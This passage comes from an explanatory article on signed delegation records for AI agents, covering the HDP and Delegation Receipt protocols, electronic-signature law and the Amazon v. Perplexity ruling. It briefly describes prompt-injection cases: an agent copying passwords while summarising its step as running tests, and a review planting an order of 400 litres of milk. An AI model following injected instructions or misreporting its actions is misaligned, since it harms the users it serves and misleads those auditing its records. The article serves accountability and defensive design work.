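The shared key also makes it awkward to extend the chain. An agent can ask the issuer to sign its hop, but then the chain can't grow offline, even though anyone can check it offline. The alternative is to give the agent a copy of the issuer's key, which would be dangerous because any agent with the key could invent the developer's approval as well as its own hop.

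The developer's approval has the same weakness, since the developer's name is only a field in a document the issuer signs. An optional credential can provide evidence that the principal is a real person. Without such evidence, the signature's value depends largely on who runs the issuer. If the company accused of acting without permission runs it, the signature is poor evidence in the company's favour, although it could be strong evidence against the company.

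An HDP token stops working when its session ends or when it expires, by default after 24 hours. HDP has no list of revoked tokens. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for sensitive work. If two people must approve, the second gets a new token that refers to the first token, so each approval remains visible, unlike with joint signatures that hide the signers.

HDP can also help investigators find some prompt injections. If an attacker makes an agent act without a token, the missing record is a warning sign if somebody expected one. But if the coding agent follows an injected instruction to copy passwords and summarizes the testing agent's hop as "run the billing tests", every signature will be valid. Dalugoda leaves it to other software to judge whether an action matches what the person approved.

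### Signing the agent's instructions

The second proposal concerns the operator, the company that builds and deploys an agent for its users. An operator can change the agent's instructions after a user has agreed to them, and the user may have no evidence of the earlier version. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a receipt that the user signs. Nelson's company, Authproof, offers a hosted service based on the protocol. The June version is an individual draft that expires on 15 December 2026.

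Suppose a café owner uses an ordering agent run by a software company. The company has instructed the agent to compare suppliers' products by price.

1. The operator shows the owner those instructions, along with the proposed limits and dates.
2. The owner signs a receipt that permits orders from one dairy until Friday and forbids changes to the delivery address. The receipt also contains a hash of the instructions.
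3. A public log records the receipt's hash and the time, and returns proof that it has done so.
4. Only then may the agent start. Before each action, it must confirm that the receipt is valid and unrevoked, that the action is within the limits, and that the instructions still have the same hash.

If the operator adds "prefer products that pay us a commission", the hash changes and the agent must refuse to act until the owner signs a new receipt. The draft describes up to 15 checks. Optional ones can detect a different model, a change in the agent's tool descriptions, or an instruction from a source not listed in the receipt.

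This is better evidence of approval than HDP's record because the owner's own key signs it. But the key appears in the receipt, so anyone checking the signature needs another source to confirm that the key is the owner's. The draft recommends but doesn't require keeping the key in secure hardware.

The public log can help prove which text the owner approved, but it can't show which text the model received. Nelson therefore goes too far in saying the log is enough to prove that an operator departed from its instructions. A dishonest operator could give the old instructions to the program that checks the hash and the new ones to the model. The draft's optional measurement of the model and its configuration could prevent this if isolated hardware produced the measurement, but an operator can leave it out.

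The operator doesn't sign the receipt either, so an owner could invent favourable instructions, sign a receipt containing them and claim that the operator had supplied them. Each entry in the agent's signed log cites the receipt that authorised the action, so an entry citing the disputed receipt would be evidence that the operator's system had accepted it. A signature from the operator at the start would be simpler and more convincing.

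The log needs an independent check too. Hashes link its entries, as in gittuf, and expose changes in the middle of the log. But Nelson acknowledges that they don't stop whoever runs the log from removing the latest entries or showing different versions to different people. The draft recommends a second, independently monitored log to detect both.

Some of the rules would be hard to use as written. Correcting a typing mistake in the instructions changes the hash, so every affected user has to sign again. The check on an instruction's source runs only if the software has labelled the action with a source, so an unlabelled action gets through. The draft also describes its replay check inconsistently. In the explanation, the check blocks simultaneous use of a receipt, which could let the agent order twice in a row. In the pseudocode, it refuses any second use within a session, which would stop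 the agent from doing anything after its first action.

### Four disputes about one order

The café owner might complain about an order in four ways. The receipt would help with more of them than HDP's record would:

| Complaint | HDP 0.1 | Delegation Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The approval is a forgery | shows only that the issuer recorded an approval | shows that the owner's key signed, if the key is known to be the owner's |
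| The operator changed the agent's instructions | has no record of the operator's instructions | shows the approved text, but not what the model received |
| The agent exceeded its limits | shows the limits | shows the limits, and the checks should block the action |
| The order was within the limits but harmful | doesn't settle it | doesn't settle it |

In the third dispute, somebody still has to prove what the agent did. The dairy's order record would probably be enough if it showed a product or address that the receipt prohibited. HDP states the purpose in ordinary language, which people can argue about. Nelson bans ordinary language from the limits so that software can apply them. Nelson's stricter format makes a breach easier to prove but captures less of what the owner wanted.

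The fourth dispute is the hardest. Suppose the café needs 40 litres of milk, but a hidden instruction in a customer review on the dairy's website leads the agent to order 400. Most of the milk will spoil before the café can use it. The dairy was on the list and milk was a permitted product, so the signatures prove that everyone followed the rules. A quantity limit would have prevented this order. AP2's mandates provide similar evidence about a purchase, and they too can show that everyone followed the rules even when the order was wrong.

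Few agents produce such evidence. Dalugoda cites an index of 30 deployed agent systems in 2025, of which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

### Contracts made by software

US law has recognised contracts made by software for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that starts actions or responds to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The café's agent and the dairy's ordering system could therefore bind both businesses.

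Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A receipt signed in secure hardware would be useful evidence, but UETA doesn't make a valid signature conclusive proof of who acted. The official comments call an electronic agent a tool, and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also say that programs may come to act autonomously, and leave it to courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happens.

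Section 10 of UETA, which covers errors, is less helpful to someone whose own agent makes a mistake. It lets an individual cancel because of their own error in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. If the owner personally typed 400 instead of 40 into the dairy's automated order form, and the form gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, the owner could cancel. The owner would have to tell the dairy promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the milk, and not have used any of it. This right probably doesn't apply when the owner's agent chooses the wrong number.

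Another rule in section 10 could apply if the café and the dairy had agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, such as a confirmation code for unusually large orders. A signed record could prove the agreement. If only the dairy failed to follow the procedure, the café could avoid an order that the procedure would have caught. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

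The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 defines a signatory as a natural person who creates an electronic signature. Companies and other legal persons create electronic seals instead, which serve as evidence of a document's origin and integrity. An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so it can't be a signatory, however strong its cryptography is. But it could help produce a document that carries its operator's seal.

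An advanced electronic signature, one of the regulation's stronger grades, requires signing data that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control. An owner who let an agent sign freely with the owner's key would have trouble meeting that condition. The owner can avoid this problem by personally signing the agent's limits and giving the agent a separate key. The agent's signatures can still serve as evidence, since the regulation bars courts from rejecting an electronic document merely because it is electronic.

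### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user may also authorize an agent to act on a site that does not want it there. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Judge Smith (2026) recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity chose not to have the browser announce when a user had activated the agent, a signal that would have let Amazon block the agent.

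Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it.

On 9 March 2026, trial judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she found Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, whatever permission the user had given. There was a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in that case that a platform could withdraw a third party's access to users' accounts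 even though the users had shared their login details. But the Ninth Circuit paused the order against Perplexity before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

On appeal, Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about who was accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that its own computers were not. The browser on the user's machine loaded Amazon's pages, and the Assistant sent screenshots of them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, and said that any intent was the user's. Amazon replied that Perplexity was responsible for the access because the Assistant acted autonomously and Perplexity's servers directed it, which Amazon said went well beyond what an ordinary browser does.

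The judges had trouble finding a suitable comparison. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August, the three judges lifted the injunction. It was the first federal appeals ruling on the CFAA and AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Smith reasoned that the CFAA covers "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation, and that the Assistant is a tool. On the evidence so far, the user accessed Amazon with its help. Perplexity did not access Amazon merely by receiving screenshots and sending directions.

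The court also noted that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so judges resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have left ordinary users open to prosecution for helping Perplexity. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. For example, Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges questioned how much customers would blame anyone else for the results of an agent they had chosen to use.

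The judges decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not have to decide whether it had authorisation. The ruling therefore does not establish that a user's permission overrides a site's objection. An operator whose agent runs on the operator's servers and contacts Amazon from there could not rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most. Smith also leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong, and says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

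On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Muse's users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

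The suit against Perplexity is still in progress. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

The dispute points to a problem for designers of agent credentials, because an agent that honestly identifies itself is easier to hold responsible but also easier to block. Sites may have commercial as well as security reasons for blocking agents. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity has said Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. If identifying an agent usually gets it blocked, operators will be reluctant to do so.

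### Who should pay for the milk

The signed records of the café's order may all be true, but none of them is a promise to pay for a mistake. The owner signed a receipt permitting orders from the dairy. The developer (the company that trained the model) signed a statement identifying the version in use. The operator's system signed a log entry for the order, and the dairy signed a confirmation for 400 litres.

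Making the owner pay would be the simplest rule. The owner chose to use an agent, benefits from it and could have set a quantity limit. Suppliers could accept orders from agents without worrying about what each customer had wanted. The rule also fits UETA's comments and the Ninth Circuit's view of the Assistant as the user's tool, although the court was deciding who had accessed a computer, not who should pay for a loss. But the owner can't inspect the model or judge how easily a review might mislead it. If owners always paid, operators and developers would have less reason to make agents safer.

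A developer can make a model harder to deceive for everyone who uses it, and usually knows more than its customers about how the model performs under attack. Liability would encourage it to invest in this work and publish the results. But the developer didn't decide to let the café's agent read reviews and place orders without confirmation. It would also be liable for prompt injection in products it had no part in designing. If the model's weights are public, the developer may have no contract with the operator and no way of knowing how the operator uses the model.

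The operator chose the model and the tools, decided when the agent should ask the owner, and kept the logs. The attacks on Cline and in GitLost show how much such choices matter. An operator can also spread occasional losses across all its customers through its prices, or buy insurance. But it can't know every customer's needs. It might respond to liability by having the agent ask for constant confirmation, and a small operator might be unable to pay for a large loss.

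The dairy had the last chance to stop the order. It knew the café normally bought 40 litres and could have asked about an order ten times as large. It also profits from the sale, and may be able to sell the milk to someone else if it learns of the mistake before delivery. But it had no access to the owner's request and may not have known that an agent placed the order. If services had to cover agents' mistakes, many would follow Amazon and refuse agents they hadn't approved. At the least, they would need a reliable way to recognise agents.

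When an agent causes harm while acting within its limits, the operator seems the best party to bear the loss by default, because it controls most of the safeguards and can recover money from others by contract. The loss should shift to the owner if the owner ignored a clear warning about the quantity, to the dairy if it skipped an agreed check, or to the developer if it misdescribed the model. Signed records would help prove these exceptions. A court or legislature could reasonably choose a different default, particularly for large businesses that configure their own agents.

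The parties can also agree in advance on who bears a loss. HDP has no field for this. Nelson's receipt has an optional section where someone could add one, but only the user signs the receipt, so the operator couldn't accept liability there. The operator would have to sign a separate contract or promise protection like that which American Express plans to offer cardholders against agents' mistakes. Such a promise would be hard to apply to the café's 400 litres of milk, because the operator would have to decide whether the owner had wanted that much.
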